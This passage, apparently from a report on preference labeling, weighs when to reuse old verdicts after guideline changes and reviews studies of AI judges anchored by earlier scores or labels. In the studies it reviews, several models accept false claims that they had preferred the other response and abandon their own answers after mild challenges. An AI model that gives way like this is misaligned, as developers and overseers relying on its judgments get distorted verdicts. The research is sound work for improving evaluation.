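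Shi and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with the labels in HH-RLHF, which are unreliable. They say the design doesn't suit judgments of tone, style or coherence, which depend on the whole text. Highlighting may also lead labelers to assume that nothing outside the marked passages matters. When a guideline is revised, only the rule changes, so there is nothing to highlight in the responses. The tool could instead show the rule's old and new wording.

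### Deciding which verdicts to reuse

When a guideline revision takes effect, the simplest safeguard is to clear every default. This is well worth doing if the revision reverses 30 percent of verdicts, because the break-even point in the earlier model was about 12 percent. However, relabeling 10,000 pairs at one to ten dollars each would cost $10,000 to $100,000, and about 7,000 of the correct verdicts would be the same as before.

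Clearing every verdict is a poor use of money when the revision is minor. A team could first have experts apply the new guideline to a random sample of 200 pairs for which they had already settled the correct verdict under the old guideline. If 10 verdicts change, the share of all correct verdicts that the revision changes is probably between 2 and 9 percent, which is below the break-even point. The team could also clear only the verdicts that the revision might affect, such as those for pairs of responses that differ greatly in length, but this works only if the team correctly predicts which verdicts are affected.

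Defaults may need to expire even if the guideline stays the same. Jäckle notes that when people repeatedly say their pay hasn't changed, a survey may carry the same old amount forward several times, and recommends testing how well reminders detect change after several rounds. A preference tool could require a blank form after one or two reuses, so that no verdict depends indefinitely on a single reading.

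The last option is to reuse verdicts only where change is rare, as surveys do with Medicare and permanent employment contracts. In preference labeling, the best candidates are pairs on which several labelers independently and strongly agreed, and which no later revision has affected. The kidney studies suggest that such judgments can be very stable. But clear pairs are probably also the quickest to judge again, so reusing their verdicts would save the least time. A mistaken verdict could also go unnoticed for a long time, because nobody would look at the pair again. By leaving a small random share of forms blank, the team could check whether these verdicts are as stable as it believes.

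### AI judges and their own earlier verdicts

An AI judge might avoid carry-forward errors. It doesn't get tired, and it retains nothing between calls unless the developer includes it in the prompt. At less than a cent per judgment, 10,000 new judgments cost under $100, so reusing old ones saves little money.

Developers include old verdicts in prompts for model judges, sometimes in the hope of improving those verdicts. In an example from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a judge receives its previous choice and an analysis of possible biases, then has to choose again. The judge sees its earlier choice before answering the full question again, and it may be no better than a person at ignoring that choice.

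In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model and let it choose again. It changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when the prompt displayed its first answer and 32.5 percent when the prompt hid it. With a displayed answer and no advice, it never changed its answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same kind of bias toward keeping a displayed answer.

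The researchers also asked the model which of two numbers was even, a question it should always get right, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model corrected about three quarters of these answers across the different kinds of advice, so it was not just copying, but it left the rest in place.

Wu tested whether AI judges detect a swapped preference, using fifteen models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model chose between two responses and explained why. Wu then calmly told the model it had preferred the other response and asked what made that one better. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33 percent.

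Wu then repeated the test with only the chosen letter, without an explanation. Acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, although the model's own contrary answer was still in the conversation. Six models kept objecting almost every time. Stored preference labels also usually record only the choice, so some judges might easily accept a wrong label as their own.

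More recently, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing an earlier score affects the grades that models give. Eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, drawn at random from below the passing mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades with this information. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect. The prompts also included an attempt number, so the previous score may not have caused all of the drop.

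The same study used GPT-4.1 to review 222 marketing messages that an older model had misclassified. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of the labels when given a blank form and 11.3 percent when shown the wrong label. For another 219 messages, which the older model had classified correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label, and its accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. A warning to ignore earlier labels prevented that fall, but a similar warning did not reduce the effect of earlier scores in a separate test with numerical grades. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased that effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the most direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt.

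Earlier verdicts on other items can also influence a judge. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on yes-or-no judgments of code, comments and meals. When 90 percent of the earlier answers in a conversation were the same, the models' answers moved toward that answer by about 5 percentage points on average. The effect was about twice as strong on items the model was unsure about, and five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty.

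Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found the opposite pattern when three models each judged 30 research proposals in one conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 66.6 percent of proposals that followed an acceptance and 73.0 percent of those that followed a rejection. The proposals came in random order, so there was no long one-sided run like the one in Temkit's experiment. The judge may have been contrasting each proposal with the last. Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for every item, which would remove both effects.

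Asking for a fresh judgment and then checking it is riskier with an AI judge than with a person, because many models give way when challenged. When Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's first answer and gave it opposing advice, Gemma switched 85 percent of the time, far more than the advice's stated accuracy justified. In Wu's experiment, the typical model abandoned its own choice 91 percent of the time after a mild suggestion to reconsider. A developer can avoid this by having the model judge each pair in a new conversation, comparing the result with the stored verdict in ordinary code, and sending disagreements to a person who sees neither verdict.
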